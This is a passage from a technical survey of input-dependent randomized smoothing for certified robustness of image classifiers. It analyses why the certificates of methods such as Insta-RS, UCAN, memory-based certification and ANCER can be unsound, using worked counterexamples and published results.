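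The paper also reports results for networks trained for the method. During training, each image has its own σ, which rises if more noise would enlarge the radius while keeping the prediction correct, and falls if the current prediction is wrong. The table gives some of the results on 500 CIFAR-10 test images, with all radii computed from the constant-noise formula. Only the second pair of rows compares networks trained on adversarial examples.

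| Network and noise at test time | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues' network, σ = 0.5 | 66.8% | 45.8% | 24.8% | 0% | 0.555 |
| Same network, σ from Insta-RS | 57.6% | 51.8% | 34.6% | 1.6% | 0.634 |
| Adversarially trained network, σ = 1 | 46.4% | 40.9% | 30.6% | 19.8% | 0.811 |
| Adversarially trained with per-image σ, σ from Insta-RS | 70.1% | 62.6% | 47.8% | 20.4% | 1.087 |

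With the existing network, the search increased the average radius by 14 percent but lowered accuracy by 9 points. The search cannot use the correct label of a test image, so it will accept a wrong answer with a larger radius. Training with per-image noise removed this drop in accuracy and gave the best results at every radius in the table. If these radii were valid, they would largely remove the trade-off between accuracy and robustness that a single σ forces.

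### An objective without a maximum

Maximizing the radius is flawed even as an optimization problem because, as Súkeník and colleagues point out, the objective usually has no finite maximum. They illustrate this with a base classifier on the plane that returns class 1 inside the unit disc around the origin and class 0 elsewhere. At the origin, noise at level σ stays inside the disc with probability 1 − exp(−1/(2σ²)). The table gives the smoothed label and the radius from the formula at the origin and at (50, 0), using exact probabilities.

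| σ | Label at the origin | Radius at the origin | Label at (50, 0) | Radius at (50, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.85 | 0 | 49.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 49.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 25.8 | 0 | 55.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 177 | 0 | 183 |
| 100 | 0 | 389 | 0 | 392 |

At the origin, the radius approaches 1 as σ shrinks and falls to zero as σ rises to about 0.85, where the two classes are equally likely. Above that, the wrong label, class 0, is more likely, and the radius grows without limit as σ increases. An ascent that starts below 0.85 therefore keeps the right label, but one that starts above it keeps the wrong label and increases σ indefinitely.

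The same thing happens whenever one class fills most of the space far from the data. As σ grows, the probability of that class approaches a value above one half, so Φ⁻¹ stays positive while σ increases without bound. With unlimited noise, the smoothed classifier would give every input the same label and an infinite radius. In practice, the cap on σ prevents this in Insta-RS, and the starting value, step size and number of steps prevent it in the method of Alfarra and colleagues. These settings therefore affect the result of the search as well as its speed.

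### Where the proof stops applying

A cap on σ does not repair the certificate. Write g_σ(x) for the class that f returns most often when x receives noise at level σ. The deployed classifier first computes σ(x) and then returns g_σ(x)(x). If R(x) is the radius that the formula gives for σ(x), the formula proves that

g_σ(x)(x + δ) = g_σ(x)(x) whenever ‖δ‖ < R(x).

A sound certificate requires that

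g_σ(x+δ)(x + δ) = g_σ(x)(x) whenever ‖δ‖ < R(x).

The two statements differ only in the noise level used at x + δ. The first uses σ(x), the level chosen for the original input. But the deployed classifier receives only x + δ, so it runs its search there and uses σ(x + δ), as in the second statement. If σ is constant throughout the ball, the two statements are the same. Otherwise the first does not imply the second, no matter how many samples are used to estimate p_A.

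The search does not force σ to stay nearly constant between nearby inputs. The radius can have several peaks as a function of σ, so a tiny change in the input can make a distant peak the highest. The search also uses random noise, so two queries with the same image can end at different noise levels. Súkeník and colleagues proved that for ImageNet-sized inputs, even a 1 percent drop in σ rules out any certificate based on class probabilities alone, and neighbouring levels in Insta-RS differ by at least 3 percent.

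Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge in the current version of their paper that the usual procedure cannot certify their classifier directly, because the classifier chooses a new σ for every input, including those inside the certified region. They add a memory of earlier inputs to restore the guarantee.

### A certified radius that contains a different label

The disc shows that the missing step can make a certificate false as well as unproved. Take the point (50, 0), where the radius keeps growing with σ, and suppose that the search stops at σ = 50. The noise lands in the disc with probability of about

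(1/(2 × 50²)) × exp(−50²/(2 × 50²)) ≈ 0.00012.

Class 0 therefore has p_A ≈ 0.99988, and the certified radius is 50 × Φ⁻¹(0.99988) ≈ 183. If p_A is instead estimated from 100,000 noisy copies, about 12 would land in the disc, and the lower confidence bound would still give a certified radius of about 173.

The origin is only 50 away from the certified input, so the certificate guarantees that it has label 0. But at the origin, a search that starts at σ = 0.25 stays at or below 0.25, because more noise reduces the radius. At σ = 0.25, class 1 has a probability of 1 − exp(−8) ≈ 0.9997, so the deployed classifier returns 1. The cap of 0.98 on the estimated probability doesn't help, since σ would then settle near 0.36 and the label would still be 1.

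The formula's guarantee holds for the classifier smoothed with σ = 50 everywhere. The noise then rarely lands in the disc, so this classifier returns 0 at every point of the plane, including the origin. The deployed classifier gives a different answer at the origin because it uses different noise there.

Súkeník and colleagues concede that their example is a bit extreme, with noise levels that differ by a factor of 200. But the certificate also fails on the same disc with the 16 noise levels of Insta-RS. At (1.1, 0), just outside the disc, the largest radius comes from σ = 1, where class 0 has a probability of 0.754 and a certified radius of 0.69. At (0.5, 0), the largest radius comes from σ = 0.25, where class 1 has a probability of 0.966 and a certified radius of 0.46. Both labels agree with the base classifier. The points are 0.6 apart, so the second lies inside the certified region of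 the first but has a different label.

### Holding the noise fixed

One response is to keep the formula and weaken the claim, as Chen and colleagues did in the last full version of their paper, from August 2021. They claimed only that x and x + δ get the same label if both receive the noise chosen for x, not that the deployed classifier gives them the same label. They called this "asymmetric robustness" and saw no particular advantage in the stronger property. They also conceded that a defender who receives a perturbed input would not know it was perturbed, and so would compute a new noise level for it.

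In the disc example, an attacker moves the input from (50, 0) to the origin. The defender computes σ = 0.25 and obtains a true certificate that, at this noise level, every point within 0.85 of the origin has label 1. The original input also had a true certificate, at σ = 50, for label 0. The attack changes the label, and the defender can't detect the change from either certificate. Using a single σ for all inputs prevents this, because the original and received inputs must then have the same label if the certified ball around the received input contains the original.

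Súkeník and colleagues judged the results of Insta-RS scientifically invalid. Chen and colleagues withdrew the Insta-RS paper in September 2021, saying they planned to rewrite the entire text and the proofs and to add experiments. Bergstrom, Sager and Anderson later raised the same objection in *Certifiably Robust Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing via Lipschitz Standard Deviation Networks*. They describe Chen and colleagues' radii as invalid for the classifier used at test time, and warn that replacing σ with σ(x) in the constant-noise formula does not give a valid radius.

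### Certification-wise noise in UCAN

In 2025, Hong and colleagues made a similar claim for the per-input variant of UCAN, which they call certification-wise noise. A small convolutional network takes the image and outputs a mean μ(x) for every pixel. A second network takes the image and this mean and outputs a noise level for every pixel. Both train together with the base classifier, using the same kind of loss as the dataset-wise pattern. Choosing the noise this way only slightly increased the time to certify an ImageNet picture, from 27.1 seconds with isotropic noise to 27.4 seconds.

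They report certified accuracies far above those of earlier methods at large radii. The table compares the accuracies at the largest radius in each of their tables, for both ways of measuring the region. The relative gains are over the best earlier method.

| Dataset and radius | Best earlier method | UCAN, enclosed ball | Relative gain | UCAN, proxy radius | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
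| MNIST, 2.25 | 40% | 97% | 142.5% | 94% | 135.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.25 | 23% | 65% | 182.6% | 57% | 147.8% |
| ImageNet, 3.5 | 19% | 38% | 100.0% | 42% | 121.1% |

The headline gain of 182.6 percent is thus a rise from 23 to 65 percent of test images. Hong and colleagues quote a gain of 121.1 percent for ImageNet using the proxy radius, but their quoted figures for the other two datasets use the enclosed ball. At smaller radii, the gains shrink or become losses. On ImageNet, UCAN's certified accuracy measured by the enclosed ball is below that of the best earlier method up to radius 1.5.

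Hong and colleagues are aware of the soundness problem and argue that UCAN avoids it. In their account, earlier methods let the noise change with the perturbation and then had to store the noise parameters to keep the guarantee valid. UCAN computes μ(x) and σ(x) from the clean input alone and uses them for every perturbation during certification, so it needs no memory. Their Theorem 7 states that if class A leads with probabilities p_A and p_B under this noise, then g(x + δ) = A for every δ with

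‖δ/σ(x)‖ ≤ R(p_A, p_B),

where the division is coordinate by coordinate and R is the certified radius for the unscaled isotropic noise.

The printed proof contains an algebraic slip. It uses the map

h_x(z) = σ(x)z + μ(x)

to turn isotropic noise around x into the noise that UCAN adds, and treats h_x(x + ε) as equal to x + σ(x)ε + μ(x). But it actually equals σ(x)x + σ(x)ε + μ(x). In one dimension with x = 10, σ(x) = 2 and μ(x) = 0, the noisy copies should centre on 10, while the map centres them on 20. The probabilities in the proof therefore belong to a different point from those in the theorem.

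Centring the map at x fixes this:

h_x(z) = x + σ(x)(z − x) + μ(x).

The remaining step, the change of units that gives the certificate for fixed anisotropic noise, yields the region in Theorem 7. In their appendix, Hong and colleagues use the correctly centred map to prove the theorem for a fixed covariance. Once μ(x) and σ(x) are held fixed, Theorem 7 is a special case of that result.

The repaired theorem is true, but it applies to a classifier that keeps σ and μ fixed at their values for the clean input x. In the proof, g(x + δ) means the class that f returns most often for x + δ + σ(x)ε + μ(x), so the perturbed input still receives the noise chosen for x. Each clean input therefore defines its own classifier, and the theorem does not relate the classifiers defined by different clean inputs.

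UCAN's prediction algorithm takes a single input, with no separate clean image, obtains μ and σ from the generator, and predicts from noisy copies of the input in the usual way. When an attacker submits x + δ, the generator computes μ(x + δ) and σ(x + δ), so the algorithm runs the classifier with its noise parameters frozen at those values. Hong and colleagues write that their region "conceptually ensures robustness" for x, "rather than actually injecting noise into the perturbed inputs", but the deployed classifier has to add noise to whatever input it receives.

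They also argue that randomized smoothing always depends on the clean input, because the certified radius is computed from the class probabilities at that input. But with constant noise, only the radius depends on the clean input. The smoothed classifier is the same function at x and x + δ, so a defender can evaluate it without knowing x.

In the 2022 paper that preceded UCAN, Hong and Hong had already considered attackers who perturb the input before certification. They noted that the procedure could then certify a wrong label, and reported that their method resisted such attacks better than earlier ones. Their experiments tested only particular attacks, so they do not turn the frozen guarantee into a guarantee for the deployed classifier.

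### How little a frozen guarantee requires

A generator designed to exploit the theorem shows how far the two classifiers can diverge. It contains an ordinary, undefended network that labels CIFAR-10 images and, for each of the ten classes, a fixed random pattern of +1s and −1s over the 3,072 pixel values. The generator runs the network on the image, outputs the predicted class's pattern as the mean μ(x), and sets σ(x) = 1 everywhere. The base classifier subtracts mid-grey and returns the class whose pattern is nearest to what remains.

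Two such patterns differ by 2 in about half of the positions, so they are about 78 apart, and the boundary between them is about 39 from each. The image itself can shift the input towards that boundary by at most about 20, and noise at σ = 1 typically shifts it by about 1. The base classifier therefore returns the undefended network's answer on almost every noisy copy. With 100,000 samples, every image gets the maximum radius of 3.8, and certified accuracy up to that radius equals the undefended network's accuracy on clean images.

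Theorem 7 holds for this system because the frozen classifier keeps the pattern chosen for the clean image. In the deployed classifier, however, the generator chooses the pattern from the perturbed image. A perturbation that fools the undefended network also makes the generator choose the wrong pattern, and the smoothing then reproduces the wrong answer, so the deployed classifier is exactly as fragile as the undefended network.

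This example shows that a classifier can have high certified accuracy under frozen noise and no robustness at all, so UCAN's figures cannot be compared with those of methods that certify the deployed classifier. It does not show that UCAN's trained generators work in the same way, but some of what Hong and colleagues observed fits the mechanism. They report that the generators produce large means to compensate for high noise levels, and that objects remain recognizable at noise levels of about 1. A mean computed from the clean image can give the classifier information about the image's class that the perturbation does not affect. The direct test would be to attack the whole deployed classifier, including the generator, with perturbations inside the stated regions.

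### When frozen noise would be enough

The fixed-noise certificate applies to a deployed classifier if the attacker cannot influence the noise parameters. In the network-traffic setting that Li studied, for example, a remote attacker cannot change the server's replies, so a noise level computed only from those replies would be the same before and after any permitted attack. The certificate would then hold in full for perturbations of the features the attacker controls, even though σ differs between connections.

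It would also apply if a trusted device computed μ(x) and σ(x) from the clean image x and sent them over a channel that the attacker could not alter, while the attacker could still alter the image on its way to the receiver. The receiver would then classify x + δ with the noise parameters computed from x. This arrangement makes sense only if the device can run the small generator but not the much larger classifier, because otherwise it could simply send the label.

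Outside such settings, the frozen radius can still serve as a diagnostic. It measures how stable one smoothed classifier is around one clean input, which can help compare noise levels during development. But a defence against someone who submits perturbed inputs needs a guarantee that also covers the noise recomputed at x + δ.

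## Restoring the guarantee by remembering earlier inputs

The constant-noise formula fails for per-input noise because the deployed classifier sets the noise at x + δ without access to the noise it used at x. In memory-based certification, the classifier stores its earlier inputs so that it can check whether x + δ lies close to one of them and keep its answer consistent. The guarantee covers only inputs that pass through the same memory, and the answers depend on the order in which those inputs arrive.

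### Regions with a stored noise level

Wang, Zhai and colleagues proposed an early version in 2021 that divides the input space into "robust regions", each with a single noise level. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) describes these regions as ℓ2 balls that the method creates and stores while it classifies test inputs. An input inside an existing region receives that region's noise level, even if another level would give it a larger certified radius.

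The method also keeps each certified ball inside one region. Suppose a region has radius 1 and a new input lies 0.7 from its centre. If the formula gives a radius of 0.5 for this input, the method can certify only 0.3, the distance to the region's edge. Every perturbation shorter than 0.3 leads to a point with the same σ, so the deployed classifier behaves like one with constant noise throughout the ball, and the formula applies.

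Wang and colleagues combined the regions with two-phase training, whose second phase gives each training image its own σ. According to Súkeník and colleagues, the method outperformed earlier ones mainly on CIFAR-10 and less so on MNIST, but both training and classification seem to need a lot of computation.

### The three cases

Alfarra and colleagues used a similar repair in the version of their paper published at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Their memory stores each earlier input xᵢ with its label Cᵢ and certified radius Rᵢ. For a new input x, the classifier first searches for σ(x) and computes a label C and a radius R in the usual way. It then compares x with each stored input using the following rule, where dᵢ is the distance between x and xᵢ.

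| Situation | Final label of x | Final radius of x |
|---|---|---|
| Same label (Cᵢ = C) | C | R |
| Different label, x inside the old ball (dᵢ < Rᵢ) | Cᵢ | the smaller of R and Rᵢ − dᵢ |
| Different label, x outside the old ball, but the balls overlap | C | dᵢ − Rᵢ |

For example, suppose the memory contains an image labelled "cat" with radius 1. If a new image is 0.6 away and the search gives "dog" with radius 0.5, the classifier changes the label to "cat" and the radius to 0.4. If the new image is 1.2 away with the same search result, it keeps the label "dog", but its radius shrinks to 0.2. If the new ball overlaps several old balls with other labels, the classifier uses the smallest remaining radius. It then adds the new image to the memory with its final label and radius. It never changes an old entry, because it has already given that answer.

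In the second case, the published code differs slightly from this rule by storing Rᵢ − dᵢ even when that is larger than R. This does not break consistency, because the new ball still lies inside the old one.

Wang and colleagues' method looks up a noise level, while this one looks up a label. The two usually agree inside a stored ball, because the constant-noise formula guarantees that f smoothed with the old input's noise level returns Cᵢ everywhere in that ball. Running the classifier again with that noise level would therefore give the stored label, unless sampling has failed.

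Like *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, *Cert-SSB* (2025) uses such a rule. Its "storage-update-based" method is part of a defence against backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a hidden trigger through the training data. The noise in both works differs between samples, so the usual certificate does not apply to either.

### What the rule guarantees

The guarantee covers any sequence of inputs that a classifier answers one at a time with the same memory. If one of these inputs lies in the stored ball of another, both get the same final label, whichever came first.

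The proof starts by showing that stored balls with different labels never overlap. This is true of an empty memory. Suppose it is true of the memory so far, and a new input x arrives. There are two possibilities:

- If x lies in an old ball with a different label, x takes that label and its new ball lies inside the old one. The old ball overlaps no ball with another label, so the new ball doesn't either.
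- If x lies in no such ball, it keeps its own label, and the rule shrinks its ball until it overlaps no ball with another label.

Balls with different labels therefore remain separate after every step. An input xⱼ that lies in the ball of xᵢ is also the centre of its own ball. The two balls share this point, so they must have the same label.

This argument does not depend on σ, p_A or the base classifier. It works for any labels and radii given to the rule, so the guarantee holds with certainty, even for an input whose confidence bound on p_A is wrong. For the same reason, the guarantee cannot be evidence that the base classifier is robust.

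### The order of arrival

The disc classifier from the counterexample above, which returns class 1 inside the unit disc and class 0 elsewhere, shows how much the order matters. Suppose the search stops at σ = 50 for the point (50, 0) and at σ = 0.25 for the origin.

| Order | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| (50, 0), then the origin | class 0, radius 183 | class 0 instead of 1, radius 0.85 |
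| The origin, then (50, 0) | class 1, radius 0.85 | class 0, radius 49.15 instead of 183 |

In the first order, the origin lies deep inside the ball around (50, 0), so it must take class 0. So must every later input in the disc, because no point of the disc is more than 51 from (50, 0), and after a single query the classifier can no longer output class 1. In the second order, both points receive the right label, and the radius at (50, 0) falls to almost exactly 49, the point's true distance from the disc. The guarantee holds in both orders because no certificate contradicts an answer, even though the first order mislabels the origin.

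Súkeník and colleagues point out that this creates a new kind of attack, in which someone manipulates the order of the inputs. They argue that a fair comparison with constant noise would use the worst certified accuracy over all orders of the test set. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that the order can matter, but reply that it makes no difference when balls with different labels never overlap, as in all of their experiments.

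An attack of this kind can also harm other users. When the classifier remembers earlier inputs, an attacker who submits a misclassified input leaves a ball around it in which everyone else receives the same wrong label. This can't happen with constant noise, because one user's inputs don't affect another's answers. On real images the balls are small compared with the distances between photographs, so the attacker would have to know fairly precisely what the victim will submit. That is hard for arbitrary photographs but easier when a fixed camera records the same scene every day.

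### An attacker who comes first

A more common problem arises even when the attacker doesn't manipulate other people's queries. An attacker normally perturbs an input before the classifier has seen it, and the clean original may never reach the classifier. The memory then has no ball around the original, so there is no earlier answer for the new one to match.

In the disc example with 16 noise levels, an attacker moves the point (1.1, 0), which has label 0 and a radius of 0.69, to (0.5, 0), where the search gives label 1. If the classifier has already classified the original point, the perturbed point falls inside its ball and receives label 0, so the attack fails. If the perturbed point arrives first, the classifier returns 1, and the attack succeeds with a perturbation of 0.6, less than the 0.69 radius that an evaluation on clean inputs would report. If the original point arrives later,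 it keeps label 0 but has a radius of only 0.14, because the ball around (0.5, 0) takes up the other 0.46 of the distance between them.

A certificate for a received input is also weaker than with constant noise. If the original input is inside the certified ball, the memory ensures that it would get the same label from now on, but the classifier might have labelled it differently if it had come first.

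The guarantee fits uses in which the clean version comes first. For example, a filter could register a set of banned pictures in advance, and altered copies uploaded later would receive the same label as long as they stay within the certified radius.

### Certified accuracy

Alfarra and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They trained and certified each baseline network at one of three fixed noise levels for its dataset. For the second version, they used the same networks but searched for a separate noise level σ for each test image, starting from the level used in training. The third version also used per-image noise in training. On CIFAR-10, it trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) with fixed noise and 150 with per-image noise. They certified all three versions with the standard sampling procedure.

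| Dataset and noise | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed | 79.9% | 40.1% | 20.2% | 0% | 0.591 |
| CIFAR-10, per image when certifying | 77.2% | 47.8% | 27.6% | 1.2% | 0.784 |
| CIFAR-10, per image in training too | 79.8% | 50.4% | 29.1% | 1.4% | 0.764 |
| ImageNet, fixed | 66.6% | 49.0% | 37.4% | 19.4% | 1.098 |
| ImageNet, per image when certifying | 67.8% | 53.6% | 42.0% | 23.4% | 1.257 |
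| ImageNet, per image in training too | 67.4% | 58.4% | 41.8% | 25.0% | 1.319 |

At radius 0.5, the search alone adds 7.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on ImageNet. Matching the training adds another 2.6 and 4.8 points, respectively. The 4.8-point gain is the hardest to interpret because Alfarra and colleagues fine-tuned existing ImageNet networks for 30 further epochs, while the baseline used them unchanged. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra training.

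For each radius, the table lists the best accuracy across networks and, for per-image noise, across numbers of search steps. A deployed system has to use one network, which makes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness more visible. With fixed noise, the CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.25 classified 74.5 percent of test images correctly and certified 40.1 percent at radius 0.5. With 600 search steps per image, certified accuracy rose to 47.8 percent, but accuracy fell to 68.1 percent. Training with per-image noise recovered most of the lost accuracy. With 1,400 steps, accuracy was 73.8 percent and certified accuracy was 50.4 percent.

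The search also helped networks trained with stronger methods. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy from 46.7 to 52.1 percent for SmoothAdv, which trains on adversarial examples, and from 43.6 to 52.3 percent for MACER, which rewards large certified radii during training. The method also works with uniform noise and the ℓ1 norm, where certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 75 to 82 percent. It increased certification time from 1.6 to 1.8 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and from 109.5 to 136 seconds for an ImageNet image.

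### No overlaps among the test images

No two balls with different labels overlapped in these experiments, so the memory never changed a label or a radius. Every figure in the table is what the constant-noise formula would have given without the memory. The experiments therefore measure how much the search enlarges the formula's radii, but not how much the memory worsens the results when such balls do overlap.

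Alfarra and colleagues suggest three reasons why there were no overlaps. Images have so many dimensions that they lie far apart. When two images are close together, the classifier tends to give them the same label. The noise levels also stay at or below about 1, which limits the radii to about 4.

The first and third reasons are probably enough to explain the ImageNet result. Two balls of radius 4 overlap only if their centres are less than 8 apart. With 150,528 values per image, the two images would typically have to differ by less than about 0.02 per value, or 5 of the 255 brightness levels, and different photographs are almost never that similar. The test also probably used only 500 images, or about 125,000 pairs, since all the ImageNet accuracies are multiples of 0.2 percent. The CIFAR-10 result is stronger evidence because it covers 10,000 test images and about 50 million pairs. CIFAR-10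 images have only 3,072 values and lie closer together, but most of the radii are below 1.

Even 50 million pairs of clean images provide little evidence of soundness, because a certificate covers x and x + δ, and the test set contains no such pairs. An attacker chooses x + δ to lie close to x and to have a different label, so the distance between two unrelated photographs doesn't show whether the attack works. To test the memory, one would have to submit perturbed images before their originals and count how many labels and radii change.

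The number of ordinary queries also matters. Súkeník and colleagues argue that overlaps would appear in larger test sets, because the distance from an image to its nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of images N grows. But for data that vary in m independent ways, the distance shrinks as N^(−1/m), so their rate is right only for points spread over a two-dimensional surface. If m were 20, halving the distance would take about a million times as many images. Ordinary traffic should therefore produce overlaps far more slowly than they suggest.

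They also argue that high dimensions don't solve the problem. Higher resolution moves images further apart, but also further from the decision boundary. Useful certificates then need more noise and larger balls, so overlaps begin at roughly the same number of images.

### A constant radius for every image

The proof leads to what Súkeník and colleagues consider probably the most serious objection. Since the rule makes any set of radii consistent, a system could drop the formula, classify with the base classifier or with very little noise, and give every image the same large radius. They estimate that a radius of 4 or 5 would cause no overlaps among the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. This system would outperform every existing method in the same evaluation without being robust.

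The paper's figure of 4 or 5 looks too high. In its experiments, the noise level starts from 0.12 at a distance of 5 and grows by 1 percent per unit of average distance between an image and its 20 nearest training images. The average level is about 0.126, so the average distance is about 10. The test set is a fifth the size of the training set, so an image's nearest four or so test images are at roughly the same distance. Balls of radius 5 overlap when their centres are less than 10 apart, so many would overlap, and nearby CIFAR-10 images often show different things.

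The argument also works with a smaller radius. With a radius of 1, two balls overlap only if the images are less than 2 apart, which is typically about 9 brightness levels per value. Pairs that close with different labels must be very rare in the test set. An ordinary undefended network labels about 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so this system would have a certified accuracy of about 95 percent at radius 1, compared with the best figure of 29.1 percent in the table above.

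In their appendix, Alfarra and colleagues agree that the memory would work with arbitrary radii in principle, but they expect poor results. Large radii would make many later inputs fall into the balls of earlier inputs, where they would lose their own label or part of their radius. Small radii would give an accurate classifier with little certified robustness. They conclude that the formula gives a better compromise.

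This reply relies on inputs often falling inside or near the balls around earlier inputs, but no conflicts occurred in the paper's own experiments. On a test set of well-separated clean images, large radii have no downside until the balls start to overlap, and the formula's radii are far below that point.

The formula does add something that the evaluation doesn't measure. When the radius comes from the formula, f smoothed with the stored noise level would also give the label that the memory imposes. An arbitrary radius doesn't ensure that any classifier would give that label. The two systems would also differ against an attacker whose input arrives first, since tiny perturbations fool an undefended network and noise-trained networks usually resist them better. But the certified radius doesn't prove this robustness, which one would have to measure with attacks.

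### Storage, speed and synchronization

The memory also grows with every input, and Súkeník and colleagues say this would be a heavy burden in autonomous driving. At one byte per value, a million ImageNet-sized inputs take up about 150 gigabytes.

Prediction also becomes slower, and Alfarra and colleagues estimate that predicting a label takes as much computation as certifying it. An input inside an old ball needs N comparisons with a memory of N inputs. Any other input needs 2N comparisons and a full certification, since the classifier has to store a radius for it. On ImageNet this takes about two minutes, whereas a classifier with constant noise can answer from 100 noisy copies in a fraction of a second. A faster variant could store uncertified inputs with a radius of zero. Later balls with other labels would then stop short of those inputs, and the guarantee would still hold.

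Storing regions also prevents parallel classification, as Sun and colleagues note of Wang and colleagues' method. If two servers handle nearby inputs at the same time, neither finds the other's ball in the memory, so they can issue contradictory certificates. The servers could still sample in parallel, but they would have to take turns checking the memory and writing to it.

The same problem arises on a larger scale when many devices use one classifier. Súkeník and colleagues give the example of mobile phones. With constant noise, a certificate issued by one phone holds on every other phone, at any time. If each phone keeps its own memory, one phone could certify a ball containing a point that another phone labels differently. Merging the memories afterwards would not help, because both phones would already have given their answers. The phones would have to consult a shared memory before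 every answer.

A device must also keep the same memory for its whole working life. Súkeník and colleagues give the example of a camera that recognizes faces at the entrance to a secure building. If it restarts and loses its stored regions, the certificates from before the restart no longer hold, and an attacker can use perturbations that those certificates had ruled out. Alfarra and colleagues list storage, running time and order dependence among the limitations of their method, and leave to future work the search for more efficient ways to make per-input certificates sound.

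## Fitting an ellipsoid to each input

The memory rule works for certified regions of any shape, so it can also keep ellipsoids consistent when their shape changes between inputs. ANCER, the per-input method of Eiras and colleagues, searches for a separate noise level for every pixel of every image and relies on memory for its guarantee. Later methods also let the ellipsoids rotate relative to the pixel axes. The objections to memory apply to those that use it, and the others certify only a classifier with frozen noise.

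### The volume objective

ANCER begins with the isotropic search of Alfarra and colleagues, which gives an input x a noise level σ_iso and a radius R_iso. It then looks for the noise levels σ₁, …, σ_d that maximize the proxy radius

r(σ₁σ₂…σ_d)^(1/d), subject to r × min σᵢ ≥ R_iso.

Here r is half the gap between Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B), and it changes with the noise level. The constraint requires the largest ball inside the ellipsoid to be at least as large as the isotropic ball, so any solution contains the isotropic region.

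The objective balances extra noise against lost confidence. Raising one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 noise levels by 1 percent raises their geometric mean by 1/3,072 of a percent, so the volume grows as long as the lost confidence lowers r by a smaller percentage than that. Pixels that barely affect the prediction therefore get stronger noise than pixels that matter to it.

The constraint is hard to enforce directly, so Eiras and colleagues relax it. They maximize

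r(σ₁σ₂…σ_d)^(1/d) + κr × min σᵢ, with every σᵢ ≥ σ_iso,

where κ, usually 2, sets the reward for a large enclosed ball. Each step averages the network's outputs over 100 noisy copies, moves the noise levels along the gradient, and resets any level that has fallen below σ_iso. After 100 steps, the standard certification procedure runs with fresh samples.

The relaxed problem does not guarantee that the ellipsoid contains the isotropic ball. Suppose a two-dimensional input has σ_iso = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, so R_iso = 0.64. Raising the second noise level to 1 lowers p_A to 0.88 and reduces r from 1.28 to 1.175. The proxy radius grows from 0.64 to 0.83, but the radius of the enclosed ball falls from 0.64 to 0.59. With κ = 2, the relaxed objective still rises from 1.92 to 2.01, so the search selects the ellipse.

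The search takes 10,000 forward and backward passes through the network, compared with 100,000 forward passes for certification. Including the isotropic search, ANCER takes 2.7 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 147 seconds for an ImageNet image, compared with 1.8 and 136 seconds for the isotropic search alone. As with isotropic memory, making a prediction takes as long as computing a certificate.

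### Memory for ellipsoids

When a new input falls inside a stored region with a different label, the isotropic rule assigns it that region's label and fits a smaller ball inside the stored one. Finding the largest ellipsoid inside another ellipsoid is much harder, so ANCER abstains instead. An attacker who perturbs a stored input within its region therefore cannot get a different label, but may cause an abstention.

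If the new input lies outside a stored region with a different label, the two regions may still overlap. ANCER first encloses each ellipsoid in a ball. If these balls are disjoint, so are the ellipsoids. Otherwise it runs an exact test. Let αᵢ and βᵢ be the half-axes of the old and new ellipsoids, and Dᵢ the distance between their centres in dimension i. The ellipsoids are disjoint exactly when some t between 0 and 1 gives

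D₁²/(α₁²/t + β₁²/(1 − t)) + … + D_d²/(α_d²/t + β_d²/(1 − t)) > 1.

The test works because a point in both ellipsoids satisfies both of their inequalities, and therefore any weighted average of them. With weights t and 1 − t, the average describes a third ellipsoid, which is empty when the condition holds. The sum has a single peak as t varies, so searching over t alone is enough.

For example, if two ellipses have half-axes of 0.32 and 1.28 and their centres are 1 apart along the short axis, the sum is 2.4 at t = ½, so the ellipses are disjoint, although their enclosing balls overlap. If the centres are instead 2 apart along the long axis, the sum is at most about 0.6, so the ellipses overlap.

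To remove an overlap, ANCER finds the point of the old ellipsoid nearest to the new centre. It then replaces the new ellipsoid with a ball inside it that stops short of that point. In the second example, the nearest point is 0.72 away, but the new ellipsoid's short half-axis limits the ball's radius to 0.32. An ellipse with half-axes of 0.32 and 0.72 would also have fitted, so the method gives up more of the region than it has to.

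### Memory for cross-polytopes

With uniform noise, the certified regions are stretched diamonds (generalized cross-polytopes). ANCER encloses each one in an ellipsoid with the same half-axes and applies the ellipsoid test. This is safe but can reduce the certified volume, because the ellipsoids may overlap even when the diamonds do not.

However, the shrinking step can leave an overlap. ANCER finds the nearest point on the facing side of the old diamond in straight-line distance, then uses the ℓ1 distance to that point as the new radius. This radius can be too large, because another point on that side may be closer in the ℓ1 norm. Eiras and colleagues argue that the choice is conservative because an ℓ1 distance is never shorter than the straight-line distance, but a longer radius makes the new region larger.

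Suppose the old diamond is centred at the origin with corners at distances 1 and 4 along the two axes. The new diamond is centred at (1.5, 1) and has all its corners at distance 1. The printed procedure shrinks it to an ℓ1 radius of 0.88. The point (0.65, 1) is then inside both regions, since its ℓ1 distance from the new centre is 0.85. A safe radius also has a simple formula. If λᵢ are the corner distances of the old diamond, it is

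(|D₁|/λ₁ + … + |D_d|/λ_d − 1) × min λᵢ,

which is 0.75 here. The reported results do not depend on this step, because the evaluation counts every overlap as an abstention.

### Storage and the stated limitations

Each memory entry now stores the image and a noise level for every pixel. At four bytes per noise level, a million ImageNet images add about 600 gigabytes to the 150 gigabytes the images take up. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that ANCER inherits the limitations of isotropic memory, and they recommend it for offline uses where speed is not critical.

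They also propose two ways to limit the memory's overhead. Operators could empty the memory whenever they update the model, since the old certificates don't apply to the new one. The classifier could also store the inputs in a k-d tree, a data structure that lets a search skip distant points. But k-d trees usually skip few points in thousands of dimensions, so they would probably help little with images.

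### Gains from per-input noise, from anisotropy and in volume

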